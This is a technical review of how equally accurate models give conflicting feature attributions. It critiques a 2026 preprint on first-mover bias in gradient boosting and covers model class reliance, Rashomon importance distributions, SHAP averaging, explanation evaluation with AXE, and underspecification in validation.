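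Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, separated the effects of the dataset and the model seed by combining seven simulated datasets with seven seeds. When they tuned several models and explained the best one, as is usual, the dataset accounted for 37.6% of the variance in feature importance and the seed for 40.6%. The remaining 21.8% was interaction and noise. Retraining with new seeds on the same data therefore changes explanations considerably, but it misses the variation between datasets, which is about as large.

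### First-mover bias in gradient boosting

Gradient boosting builds a model from many small decision trees, fitting each tree to the errors that the earlier ones left. A version that uses straight lines instead of trees shows how an arbitrary first choice can shape the result. In the regression example with a correlation of 0.99, x1 and x2 are equally good first choices, so sampling noise determines which is fitted first. If it is x1, the best line has a slope of 1.99, because x1 also predicts nearly all of x2's contribution. This leaves x2 − 0.99·x1 plus noise, and the best line in x2 has a slope of only about 0.02. After these two steps the model's coefficients are (1.99, 0.02), and its expected error is just 2% above the minimum. Further steps would slowly correct the imbalance, reaching about (1.37, 0.63) after 100 steps, but a procedure that stops once the error barely improves would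 stop before then.

Trees differ because a single split only separates values of x1 above a threshold from those below it, so the errors still contain a pattern that more splits on x1 can fit. Caraker and colleagues propose that this gives the first feature a lasting advantage, which they call first-mover bias. They simulated a group of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. The top feature's share of the group's importance grew steadily as they added trees to a single model, but stayed flat when they averaged independent models with the same total number of trees. The growth is better evidence for their mechanism than the flat result, because averaging would even out arbitrary preferences whatever their cause.

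They also found that a single model with about 15,000 trees gave the least reproducible rankings. At a feature correlation of 0.9, the average rank correlation between repeated runs was 0.938, against 0.958 for an ordinary tuned model. First-mover bias can't explain the whole difference, because the large model also predicted worse, with a typical error of 0.733 against 0.613, and its rankings were the least reproducible even when the features were uncorrelated.

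Caraker and colleagues predict the size of the advantage by assuming that, over T trees, the first feature receives T/(2 − ρ²) splits and every other feature in its group receives (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between two features in the group. The factor 1 − ρ² is the share of one feature's variance that remains once the other is known. If attributions are proportional to split counts, the first feature's attribution is 1/(1 − ρ²) times that of each other feature, a ratio that grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

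An experiment compared this prediction with split counts from XGBoost, using 100 trees, 2,000 observations, two groups of five features and 30 seeds per setting. Trees of depth 1, known as stumps, make a single split.

| Correlation | Predicted ratio | Measured, depth 1 | Measured, depth 3 | Measured, depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.65 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
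| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 |

The prediction fails at high correlations, where it matters most. For stumps at a correlation of 0.95, the predicted ratio is 10.26, almost five times the measured 2.16. At depth 3, the measured ratio hardly depends on correlation. Caraker and colleagues describe their formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions and offer a corrected version, 1/(1 − αρ²), where α is the share of a feature's signal that a tree captures. For stumps, the best-fitting α is 0.60, close to 2/π (about 0.64), the share of a normal variable's variance that a split at the mean preserves. This version fits the stumps much better, but it levels off at 2.5 as the correlation approaches 1, instead of diverging as claimed in the abstract.

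Several of the derivation's assumptions were doubtful from the start. It requires a small learning rate, so that each tree corrects only a little of the error, but this test used a rate of 1. For a group of five features with a correlation of 0.95, the assumed split counts add up to 1.27T, but T stumps make only T splits. The derivation also assumes that attributions are proportional to split counts, but on a breast cancer dataset the attribution per split varied between features, with a standard deviation of 35% of its mean for stumps and 66% for trees of depth 6.

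### Other kinds of model

Caraker and colleagues give an infinite ratio for the lasso at any positive correlation, reasoning that it keeps exactly one feature of each correlated group and sets the others to zero. The lasso can do this when features are identical, but otherwise it need not. With unlimited data from the regression example, a lasso that minimizes half the mean squared error plus 0.5 times the sum of the absolute coefficients gives both features a coefficient of about 0.75.

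A random forest also has many trees, but each is trained separately on its own bootstrap sample, so no tree depends on the errors of another. Caraker and colleagues argue that T trees give each of m interchangeable features about T/m splits, with deviations on the order of √T, so the ratio between two features' split counts approaches 1 as the forest grows. This describes the average over datasets better than it describes a single forest, whose trees all draw on the same dataset. If x1 looks better by one standard error in that dataset, and each tree uses whichever feature looks better in its own sample, adding trees brings the split counts closer to 84:16 than to 50:50. Even a ratio close to 1 wouldn't make a ranking stable, since a tiny difference is enough to put one feature first. The preprint reports no experiments on the lasso or random forests.

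There is no formula for neural networks, but Caraker and colleagues tested them on the breast cancer data. Across 20 small networks with different random starting weights, 87% of feature pairs changed order often enough to count as unstable, compared with 37% for XGBoost. SHAP values for networks are approximations that involve random sampling, so the researchers also repeated the calculation 20 times on one fixed network. The sampling alone made 11% of pairs unstable, so differences between the networks account for most of the instability.

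The kind of model used can affect an explanation more than the random seed does. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) made 93,510 comparisons, across 24 datasets, between models that gave the same prediction. In 35.4% of them, the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP values was below 0.5. Models of the same kind mostly agreed, while tree-based and linear models often did not. In one example, XGBoost and logistic regression both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the main factor in the explanation is prior convictions for XGBoost and age for logistic regression.

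Thackshanaramana traces the gap to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Trees can represent interactions but linear models can't, so if the true relationship contains one, the gap should persist with any amount of data. But the paper counts two models as agreeing if they give the same yes-or-no answers on the dataset, and such models can still produce different scores or behave differently on other inputs. The paper notes in its proof that SHAP values depend only on a model's outputs and the distribution of the features. Two models of any kind with identical outputs everywhere would therefore get identical SHAP values under the same value function. The disagreements thus reflect real differences between the models that don't show up in their yes-or-no answers. Models of the same kind can also disagree, as the linear models (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5)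 do.

### What the Lean proofs certify

Caraker and colleagues used Lean to check that 305 theorems and lemmas follow from 16 axioms and each result's stated hypotheses. The Attribution Impossibility uses none of the axioms, only the Rashomon property as a hypothesis. The check puts its logic beyond reasonable doubt, though the proof is so short that there was little doubt before. Lean can't be used to determine whether a given training procedure has the Rashomon property.

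The proof of the attribution ratio takes the split counts as axioms. Lean verifies that dividing one assumed count by the other gives 1/(1 − ρ²), but not that any boosting program produces such counts. The measured ratio of 2.16 contradicts the axioms but doesn't invalidate the proof. Caraker and colleagues also constructed an artificial example with four features and four models that satisfies all 14 axioms of their main system. This shows that those axioms don't contradict one another, but not that they describe XGBoost.

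Checking the proofs in Lean exposed two contradictions. One came from an early axiom, which implied that each feature ranks first equally often in any collection of models. That is false if the collection contains the same model many times. The paper replaced both faulty axioms with conditional versions. It also lists its theorem on symmetric training procedures among the formalized results, although it calls one step of the argument informal. The formal version must therefore either assume that step or prove it some other way.

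### How often rankings flip

In the preprint's survey of 77 public datasets, 52 (68%) showed unstable attributions. For each dataset, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds and compared their SHAP values on a fixed sample of rows. They looked only at pairs of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5, which 71 of the datasets contained. They counted a pair as unstable if more than 10% of the models, meaning at least three of the 20, ordered it differently from the majority, which corresponds to a flip rate of at least 27%. They counted a dataset as unstable if it had at least one unstable pair.

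This is weaker than the claim in the preprint's introduction that the "most important feature" changes in 68% of the datasets. The pair that flips may lie at the bottom of the ranking, where the order hardly matters. Datasets with more features also have more pairs that could flip, and the share of unstable datasets rises from 35% among those with fewer than 20 features to 93% among those with 20 or more. The survey had no comparison group of uncorrelated pairs, so it can't show how much of the instability is due to correlation.

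Caraker and colleagues consider 68% a conservative lower bound, because a sample of 20 models will often miss a pair that just over 10% of all models order differently from the rest. But the estimate could also be too high, because a pair that only 5% of models order differently still has a 7.5% chance of being counted as unstable. A dataset with 20 such pairs would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm if the pairs were independent. The result is not peculiar to one configuration of XGBoost. When they repeated the analysis on eight datasets with three different settings, between four and six of the datasets were unstable each time.

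The most detailed example is the breast cancer dataset, which has 30 features for each of 569 tumour samples. Two of these features, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", measure nearly the same thing and have a correlation of 0.98. Their flip rate across 50 XGBoost models was 48%. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, flipped only 2% of the time. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, no correlated pair was unstable, although age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86. Evidently, collinearity makes a ranking unstable only when the features also matter about equally.

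Each breast cancer model was trained and tested on its own split of the data, so the 48% reflects differences in both the seed and the data. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this. When they repeated the experiment with one fixed split, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435. The instability isn't specific to SHAP. Permutation importance, which scrambles a feature's values, made 91% of pairs unstable, compared with 41% for SHAP in the same comparison.

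The authors also simulated how far apart two true effects must be before the ranking settles, but their results conflict. The preprint contains two sets of flip rates for a correlation of 0.9:

| Difference between the effects | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First table | 50% | 50% | 48% | 40% | 40% | 19% | 0% |
| Second table | 50.5% | 47.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

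The flip rate at a difference of 0.2 (effects of 1.1 and 0.9) is 48% in one table and 0% in the other. The preprint describes the second sweep as finer, but both sweeps use the same seven differences, and the description doesn't explain the discrepancy. The preprint's conclusions from the two tables are incompatible. The first is that effects must differ by nearly a factor of two at this correlation before the ranking is stable, and the second is that instability disappears abruptly between differences of 0.1 and 0.2. A similar conflict occurs at a correlation of 0.95, where effects of 1.5 and 0.5 give a flip rate of 27% in one place and 0% in another.

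A threshold that depends only on correlation is unlikely, because larger samples also make unequal effects easier to tell apart. Until someone reruns the simulations, they support only a general pattern: rankings become more stable as the difference between effects grows, and stability requires a larger difference when features are more strongly correlated.

### Two aims of explanation

If one model relies mainly on x1 and another mainly on x2, correct explanations of the two models should differ. Caraker and colleagues accept this, and call faithfulness a goal for explaining a particular model and stability a goal for explaining what a class of models learns. In an appendix, they describe the attribution problem as "trivially impossible" because a fixed ranking can't match models whose feature rankings differ. In their paper on first-mover bias, they also call it legitimate to credit only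 one feature of a correlated pair if the model uses only that one.

The theorem therefore rules out a single ranking that serves both aims, but each aim can still be pursued separately. An engineer debugging a deployed model needs that model's attributions, even if a retrained model would have different ones. A medical researcher who wants to know whether perimeter or area is the better sign of a malignant tumour can't rely on a single model's ranking, because the next model may well reverse it. The researcher needs a statement about many models, such as an average over them, and may have to accept a tie.

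The impossibility therefore matters when people use one model's ranking to answer a question about something other than that model. This mistake is common, and the flip rates show that it can have consequences. Conflicting rankings don't imply a defect in SHAP, which may describe each model correctly. Other theorems address whether attributions reliably describe even one fixed model.

### Is a fairness audit a coin flip?

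Caraker and colleagues apply their theorem to audits for proxy discrimination, in which a model disadvantages a group through a feature that stands in for a protected attribute, as a postcode can for race. In their example, an auditor flags a model if SHAP ranks the proxy above a correlated but acceptable feature such as income. They claim that if the two features have similar average importance, an audit of a single model flags it with probability close to 1/2, and two independent audits contradict each other half the time.

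These probabilities apply to retraining, since the two independent audits examine models trained with different seeds. Two auditors who apply the same method to the same trained model will get the same ranking, apart from any sampling error in the SHAP values. The existence of other possible models doesn't make it random whether the deployed model relies more on postcode than on income.

Even for retrained models, the claim's conditions are too loose to give 1/2. For a single-model audit, they allow the average gap between the two attributions to be as large as a significance cut-off, such as 1.64, times the gap's standard deviation. If the gap is roughly normally distributed and its average is one standard deviation, the same feature ranks first in 84% of models, and two audits disagree 27% of the time. The proof relies on the theorem on symmetric training procedures, which gives 1/2 only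 when the features are exactly interchangeable.

Rank order is also a poor test for discrimination. If x2 is the proxy in the model with coefficients (1.5, 0.5), it ranks second and the model passes the audit, even though raising x2 by one unit changes the prediction by 0.5. An auditor would learn more from the size of the proxy's effect than from its rank.

An audit of one model provides little information about the next model from the same training procedure. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 XGBoost models with five correlated income features. Of the 6,602 rejected applicants, 43.2% received a different main reason for rejection depending on which model was used. Each reason can be correct for the model it explains, but a lender that retrains its model can't assume that its earlier audit, or the reasons it gave earlier applicants, still apply.

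## Which conclusions survive across all the equally good models?

In the regression example with a correlation of 0.99, the good models (2, 0) and (0, 2) rely on different features, but the coefficients of every good model add up to about 2. A statement that holds throughout the Rashomon set doesn't depend on which good model an analyst happened to train. Analysts can use several procedures to look for such statements or to summarize the whole set in some other way.

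### Model class reliance

Fisher and colleagues define a model's reliance on a feature as the expected loss after scrambling the feature divided by the ordinary expected loss, so a ratio of 1 means no reliance. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest ratio in the Rashomon set. To compute it, an analyst chooses a class of models, a reference model and a tolerance, then searches for the lowest and highest ratios among models within the tolerance.

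For a linear model with coefficients b1 and b2 and squared error, the reliance on x1 is

1 + 2·b1·[Cov(y, x1) − b2·Cov(x1, x2)] / (expected loss).

In the regression example, the two covariances are 1.99 and 0.99. The ratio for x1 is 3 for the model (1, 1), 8.8 for (2, 0) and 1 for (0, 2). With a tolerance of 0.02, model class reliance on x1 runs from 1.0 to 8.8, and by symmetry the range for x2 is the same. A good model may therefore make no use of either one of the features or depend on it almost entirely.

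The procedure also works for groups of features. If the analyst scrambles x1 and x2 together, the ratio lies between 8.3 and 9.4 for every model in the set. All good models therefore depend heavily on the pair, although they differ in how much they depend on each feature. Fisher and colleagues interpret a low upper end of a range to mean that an analyst can drop the feature with little loss of accuracy, and a high lower end to mean that every good model depends on it.

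The range depends on the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.005 instead of 0.02, the reliance on x1 runs from 1.5 to 5.5, so every model in the smaller set relies on x1. An analyst has to justify the tolerance on other grounds, such as how much accuracy the model's users would give up.

Sampling error is a further difficulty. Fisher and colleagues prove that a range computed from a sample covers the true range with high probability if the analyst first widens the tolerance. Suppose the range is for a model's prediction about one person, and no model's loss on any observation differs from the reference model's by more than 1. With 10,000 observations, 95% confidence requires adding 0.027 to the tolerance, which more than doubles the 0.02 used above. They call the intervals this method gives for reliance impractically wide and use bootstrap samples instead to gauge the uncertainty. Finding the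 ends of the range is tractable for linear models, but they left it as an open problem for neural networks.

A range for a whole class can provide information about a model that outsiders cannot inspect. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, by searching a flexible class of models that predict COMPAS scores. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies are probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This inference assumes that at least one good model in the class relies on these characteristics as much as COMPAS does. This is weaker than assuming that COMPAS itself belongs to the class, but nobody can check it without access to COMPAS.

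### Partial orders

A partial order ranks some pairs of features and leaves others unranked. An analyst can derive one from a Rashomon set by placing one feature above another only if every good model does. The result never contains a cycle, because if all models put a above b and b above c, they also put a above c. Caraker and colleagues credit Laberge and colleagues (2023), who studied consensus across sets of good models, with observing that feature rankings are inherently partial. Causal graphs similarly use undirected edges to leave the direction of some relationships open.

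In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) simulated 10,000 credit scores from a linear formula with four independent features, trained five kinds of model that all had low error, and compared their SHAP values with those of the formula.

| | Inquiries | History | Utilization | Delinquencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True formula | 37.5 | 31.25 | 25 | 24 |
| Random forest | 35.8 | 29.6 | 24 | 22.4 |
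| Support vector machine | 35.6 | 27.7 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 36.5 | 30.5 | 23.8 | 23.4 |
| Convolutional network | 37.8 | 35.4 | 22.6 | 25.4 |
| Recurrent network | 41.8 | 31.4 | 23.7 | 22.1 |

All five models rank inquiries first and history second, but three rank utilization third and two rank delinquencies third. The partial order therefore keeps five of the six pairs and leaves utilization and delinquencies unranked relative to each other. Utilization matters slightly more than delinquencies in the true formula, so the partial order omits one true ranking but contains no false ones.

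If even one model ranks a pair of features differently, that pair drops out of the order, so a wider tolerance can only reduce the number of ranked pairs. Correlated features lose their ranking first. If the true coefficients in the regression example were 1.1 and 0.9, giving the two features equal weight would raise the expected loss by only 0.0002. With uncorrelated features, it would raise the loss by 0.02. A tolerance of 0.01 would therefore preserve the ranking of the uncorrelated features but not the correlated ones.

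### The Rashomon importance distribution

Ranges and partial orders depend on the most extreme of the good models. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* describes the whole set instead, and also takes account of variation between samples. The procedure for one feature has five steps:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample from the data.
2. Find every model in the class whose loss on this sample is within the tolerance.
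3. Compute the feature's importance in each of these models.
4. For every value k, record the share of the models in which the importance is at most k.
5. Repeat this for many bootstrap samples and average the shares.

The output is a cumulative distribution, which shows an analyst the median importance and the range of the middle half of the values. About 738 bootstrap samples (ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²)) are enough to estimate the curve at a given importance value k to within 0.05 with 95% probability, whatever the size of the dataset. This guarantee covers only the error from using a limited number of bootstrap samples.

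In the regression example, suppose the sample is very large, the tolerance is 0.02 and importance is measured by the coefficient. The distribution for x1 then extends from about 0 to 2, and half of the good models have x1 coefficients between 0.6 and 1.4. Such shares depend on how one counts models. If a class contained many near-duplicates of (2, 0) and few of (0, 2), the distribution for x1 would shift towards 2 without any change in the data. The shares are therefore not probabilities that a claim about the world is true.

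The paper proves that the distribution converges to the feature's importance in the true data-generating process, assuming that good models with losses close to those of the true process also have importances close to its own. The paper shows that this assumption holds, with unlimited data, for linear models and for sums of one-feature curves. Its proof for linear models relies on the Rashomon set shrinking to the true model as the tolerance goes to zero. At a correlation of 1 this doesn't happen, because (2, 0) and (0, 2) have exactly the same loss as (1, 1). The theorem therefore applies only when the data identify the importance.

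### Searching for good models

All these procedures require finding the good models, but listing every one is infeasible for most model classes. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, by Li, Deng and Barnard, proposes a sampler that works with any reference model and any loss function. It returns a small set of good models with diverse attributions. On a synthetic task and five real datasets, it covered a comparable or wider range of attributions than exhaustive methods such as TreeFARMS, with up to about 100 times fewer models.

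A sample chosen for diversity works well for finding ranges and partial orders, but it would distort a Rashomon importance distribution by including too many unusual models. It also can't prove a claim about all good models, only disprove one. For example, even if a thousand sampled models use x1, a good model that ignores x1 may still exist, and finding it would disprove the claim that all good models need x1. The sampled range can therefore be too narrow but, apart from estimation error, never too wide.

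### Averaging SHAP values over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues recommend DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), which trains multiple models with different random seeds, computes each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and averages these values across the models. DASH doesn't change the deployed model or its predictions. In a fuller version, the analyst also varies the training settings and selects models that use the features in different ways.

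A Z-test then looks for unstable pairs. For two features, the test statistic is

Z = (average gap between their attributions) / (s/√M),

where s is the standard deviation of the gap across models. If |Z| is below 1.96, the analyst reports a tie. The preprint requires at least five models, but the cut-off is too lenient for so few. If the gaps are normally distributed with a true average of zero, five models give a |Z| above 1.96 about 12% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A small |Z| doesn't show that two features are equally important either. If the true gap is 0.3 standard deviations, the expected Z with 25 models is only about 1.5, so the test will usually report a tie.

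The number of models needed depends on the ratio Δ/σ, where Δ is the true average gap and σ is its standard deviation across models. The average of M gaps has a standard deviation of σ/√M. If this average is roughly normal, it has the wrong sign with probability Φ(−Δ√M/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this probability to 5% gives M = 2.71 σ²/Δ², since 1.645² is 2.71. For Δ/σ = 0.5, the formula gives 10.8, so 11 models are enough. For Δ/σ = 0.15, it gives about 120.

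If each ensemble has a 5% chance of getting the order wrong, two independent ensembles disagree 9.5% of the time. To reduce this disagreement to 5%, an analyst needs 16 models for Δ/σ = 0.5 and 169 for Δ/σ = 0.15. Caraker and colleagues suggest estimating Δ and σ from a pilot run of five models, but the standard error of the estimated ratio is then about 0.45, three times the ratio of 0.15. An analyst who needs more than a hundred models could therefore easily conclude from the pilot that a handful is enough.

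The ratio of 0.15 comes from "worst perimeter" and "worst area" in the breast cancer data. Ensembles of 25 models still disagreed about this pair 29.8% of the time, not far from the 35% that the normal approximation implies. At 50 models, the preprint reports no disagreement, although the approximation implies 25%, possibly because the experiment drew its ensembles from a pool of only 50 models. If they were drawn without replacement, all ensembles of 50 would be identical.

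### DASH compared with other methods

Caraker and colleagues tested DASH on synthetic data with 1,000 observations and two groups of five correlated features. The table gives the flip rates for pairs of features in the same group.

| Method | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.9 | Pairs ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 16.0% | 16.4% | 18.7% | all |
| Bootstrap SHAP | 16.2% | 16.1% | 18.8% | all |
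| DASH, 25 models | 3.8% | 3.1% | 3.7% | all |
| Confidence intervals | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.1% | about 55% |

Bootstrap SHAP reduces the noise in calculating SHAP values for one model, so it can't remove differences between models. The confidence-interval method ranks a pair only if the two features' intervals don't overlap, which leaves nearly half of the pairs unranked. At a correlation of 0.9, its flip rate of 3.1% is no clear improvement on the 3.7% for DASH, because the 95% intervals for the two rates overlap almost completely. The rates also cover different pairs, since DASH ranks the hard ones too. The preprint describes this experiment inconsistently. It mentions 20 pairs in one place and 40 in another, and its summary gives flip rates below 1% with 25 models.

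DASH ranked every pair of features in this test, although Caraker and colleagues say it addresses their impossibility theorem by reporting ties. Because averaging is equivariant, a ranking without ties would still reverse two interchangeable features in half of all comparisons between fresh datasets, however many models were averaged. The 3.7% reversal rate therefore means that either the features had different effects or the compared rankings came from the same data.

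If the models were all trained on the same data, DASH may only have made chance patterns in that dataset reproducible. Suppose an analyst refits the regression example to 25 bootstrap samples from one dataset and applies the Z-test to the two coefficients. In about 70% of datasets, the analyst will conclude that one feature is more important, although the two are interchangeable. With 100 refits, this will happen in about 85% of datasets. Training more models reduces the uncertainty about the average refit but not the uncertainty due to the data. For a claim about the population, the appropriate standard error is roughly s, the spread of the bootstrap refits, rather than s/√M.

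### Is the average optimal?

Caraker and colleagues claim that DASH is Pareto-optimal among unbiased methods that report ties for symmetric features, meaning that no such method ranks the remaining features more stably with the same number of models. Their proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimators. They take this limit to be σ²/M, where σ² here is the variance of a single feature's attribution, and an average over M models attains it.

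The limit is σ²/M if attributions are normally distributed, but it can be lower for other distributions. If they followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the median of a large ensemble would have half the variance of the mean. Normality is doubtful given the preprint's own account of gradient boosting, in which a feature gets a high attribution if the first tree uses it and a low one otherwise. The preprint recommends the median for heavy-tailed attributions, but its optimality theorem doesn't include this exception.

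The sample mean has the lowest variance among estimators that are unbiased for every distribution with finite variance. This weaker claim is a standard result and does not require normality. The median is not in this group of estimators, because it generally differs from the mean when the distribution is skewed.

The proof that DASH produces exact ties also relies on a restrictive assumption, that the ensemble is balanced, meaning each feature of a group is the first-mover in the same number of models. For a group of two, 25 models can never be balanced, and 24 models with random seeds are balanced only 16% of the time. For a group of five, 25 models are balanced 0.2% of the time. The proof also assumes that split counts translate into attributions at the same rate in every model. In practice, ties come from the Z-test, which sometimes ranks features that are really tied.

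### Does the average describe any model?

Suppose a training procedure produces the model (2, 0) half the time and (0, 2) the other half. The average attributions of x1 and x2 are equal, although each model uses only one of them. Scrambling x1 multiplies the first model's loss by 8.8 and leaves the second's unchanged. The average of these ratios is 4.9, which matches neither model's ratio, nor the ratio of 3 for the averaged model (1, 1).

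The usual reply is that the average describes the training procedure, by estimating what attribution to expect from the next model. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues advise reporting that model's own SHAP values, with a warning about instability, alongside the DASH average. This answers the objection as long as nobody presents the average as an explanation of the deployed model. But even as a description of the procedure, the average does not show whether the models cluster around it or fall into two opposing groups. The distribution of attributions across the models would show this.

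An analyst could also deploy the ensemble, so that the average describes a real model. The SHAP values of an averaged prediction are the averages of the individual models' SHAP values. DASH, however, averages absolute values, which don't cancel when the signs differ between models. For example, the models (2.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 2.5) each have an expected loss only 4.5% above the minimum, and their average is (1, 1). DASH's attributions for both features would be 50% larger than the averaged model's. Fisher and colleagues raise the broader concern that many different ensembles may fit the data equally well, in which case the ambiguity reappears among ensembles.

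### Can explanations tell good models apart?

Anyone choosing one model from a Rashomon set needs to know how its members differ. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that explanations should reveal these differences and that common measures of explanation quality hide them. Several of these measures compare only the order and signs of the features with those in a reference explanation, so they give any explanation the same score for a linear model with coefficients (0.7, 0.3) as for one with (0.5, 0.3), even though the first feature has more relative weight in the first model.

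Rawal and colleagues propose a measure called AXE, which tests whether the features an explanation ranks highest can predict the model's output. For each data point, AXE finds the nearest points in the dataset using only those features, and predicts the model's output from the model's outputs at these neighbours. The score is the share of correct predictions.

One test of AXE used models built to deceive SHAP and LIME. On real data, these models base their decisions on a protected characteristic such as race or gender. On the artificial inputs that SHAP and LIME generate, they respond to a harmless "foil" feature instead, so the explanations point to the foil. In all ten cases, from three datasets on credit and crime, AXE scored the correct explanation higher than one that named a foil. Two measures that perturb the inputs failed in three and seven of the ten cases.

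This test was favourable to AXE because the protected characteristic alone determined the models' decisions. That characteristic predicted at least 95% of their outputs, while the foils predicted between 68% and 77%. Collinear features are much harder to separate. If a model answers yes whenever x2 is positive, and x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.99, the sign of x1 predicts 95.5% of the model's answers. AXE would then score an explanation that wrongly names x1 almost as highly as the correct one. At a correlation of 1, it would score them equally.

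When x1 always equals x2 in the real data, two of the principles that Rawal and colleagues propose come into conflict. The first is that explanations should differ when models use different internal mechanisms. The second is that explanations of real cases should not depend on how a model behaves away from the real data. The models (2, 0) and (0, 2) use different features but give the same output for every real input. Their outputs differ only on artificial inputs in which x1 and x2 differ, and the second principle rules those inputs out.

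## Can a validation set choose between equally good models?

Developers often train several candidate models and compare them on a validation set, a sample of labelled cases not used in training. Caraker and colleagues apply their symmetry theorem to this comparison, asking whether a selection rule can be faithful, stable and complete. A faithful rule ranks first whichever model has the lower loss on the validation set, and a stable rule gives the same ranking for every validation set. They assume that if two models have similar expected losses, some validation set favours the first and another favours the second. Under this assumption, no rule can have all three properties, for the same reason as with feature rankings.

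The assumption also holds for models of very different quality. It requires only that two conflicting validation sets exist, and they do whenever each model gets some case right that the other gets wrong. For example, a model with 99% accuracy loses to one with 60% on a set of cases that only the weaker model gets right. The theorem therefore covers almost any pair of models, but it doesn't show how often the worse model will score higher on a randomly drawn validation set.

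### How many cases are enough?

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, disagree on 10% of cases and differ by 0.5 percentage points in accuracy. Only the better model is right on 5.25% of cases, and only the worse one on 4.75%. With 1,000 validation cases, the better model leads by five correct answers on average, but the standard deviation of this lead is ten. If a coin toss settles ties, the better model therefore loses 31% of the time. Two developers with separate validation sets of this size would choose different models 43% of the time.

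When the two models disagree on 10% of cases, about 10,800 cases reduce the probability of choosing the worse model to 5%. If they disagreed on only 1% of cases and the gap in accuracy were the same, about 1,080 would be enough, because cases on which the models agree add nothing to the difference between their scores. The table gives the probability of choosing the worse model when the models disagree on 10% of cases.

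| Validation cases | Gap of 0.5 points | Gap of 0.05 points | No gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31% | 48% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 6% | 44% | 50% |
| 100,000 | below 0.001% | 31% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | below 0.001% | 6% | 50% |

In the last column, the two models are equally good, and the figure is the probability that a given one of them loses. This is the only column in which the conflict between validation sets persists however many cases the developer collects. In the other columns, the conflict depends on sample size. Caraker and colleagues attribute the reversals to finite-sample noise, yet they call the resulting instability a mathematical inevitability.

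They also claim that a fixed choice between models with similar losses disagrees with half of all validation sets, but their proof covers only equal losses. In the example with a gap of 0.5 points, always naming the better model disagrees with 31% of validation sets of 1,000 cases and 5% of sets of 10,800. Even when expected losses are equal, the figure may not be one half. Suppose that model A's loss is 1 lower than model B's on 90% of cases and 9 higher on the rest, so their average losses are equal. With five validation cases, A wins whenever the set contains none of the cases where its loss is higher, which happens 59% of the time. A's share of wins approaches 50% only in larger samples.

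A developer who cares only about accuracy on cases of the same kind loses little by choosing the wrong model. In the example, picking the model that scores higher on 1,000 cases loses an average of 0.15 percentage points of accuracy. When the models disagree on 10% of cases, the average loss is at most about 0.17 points whatever the true gap, because a large gap is easy to detect and missing a small one makes little difference to accuracy.

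Caraker and colleagues recommend cross-validation, which divides a dataset into parts called folds and validates on each in turn after training on the rest. They state that the variance of the comparison falls in proportion to the number of folds. But dividing 1,000 cases into more folds doesn't add cases, so the probability of choosing the worse candidate stays near 31%. Cross-validation also trains new models for each fold, so it compares training procedures, whereas the theorem is about a fixed list of trained models. It doesn't identify ties unless someone decides how small a difference counts as one.

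### Equal loss, different behaviour

A validation set compares models only on the kind of data it contains. In the regression example, the models (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) are equally accurate on the original distribution. If the second instrument develops a fault and reads 1 too high, the first model's expected squared error rises from 1.005 to 1.255 and the second's to 3.255. A small sample recorded with the faulty instrument would separate them easily.

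D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) made this problem widely known in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the case counts determine this difference but not β or D separately. A transmission rate of 0.2 per day with an infectious period of 10 days gives the same early growth as a rate of 0.6 with a period of 2 days. But at the peak, about 15% of the population is infected with the first pair of values and about 1.5% with the second. The forecast depends on the starting value of the fitting procedure until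 later case counts or clinical data on D can distinguish between the two.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in neural networks by training models that differed only in their random seed, then giving them "stress tests" of behaviour that ordinary validation doesn't measure. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The copies' accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The copies that did best on ordinary images were not reliably the best on altered ones, so a developer could not have used the ordinary test to find the more robust copies.

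Copies with similar accuracy also disagreed about individual images. Two copies gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary test images and for 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Part of this increase comes from the choice of categories, since the copies disagreed on 24.5% of the ordinary images from categories that the two collections share. Copies of a larger classifier trained on much more data disagreed less, but their disagreement still rose from 9% to 25% in the same comparison.

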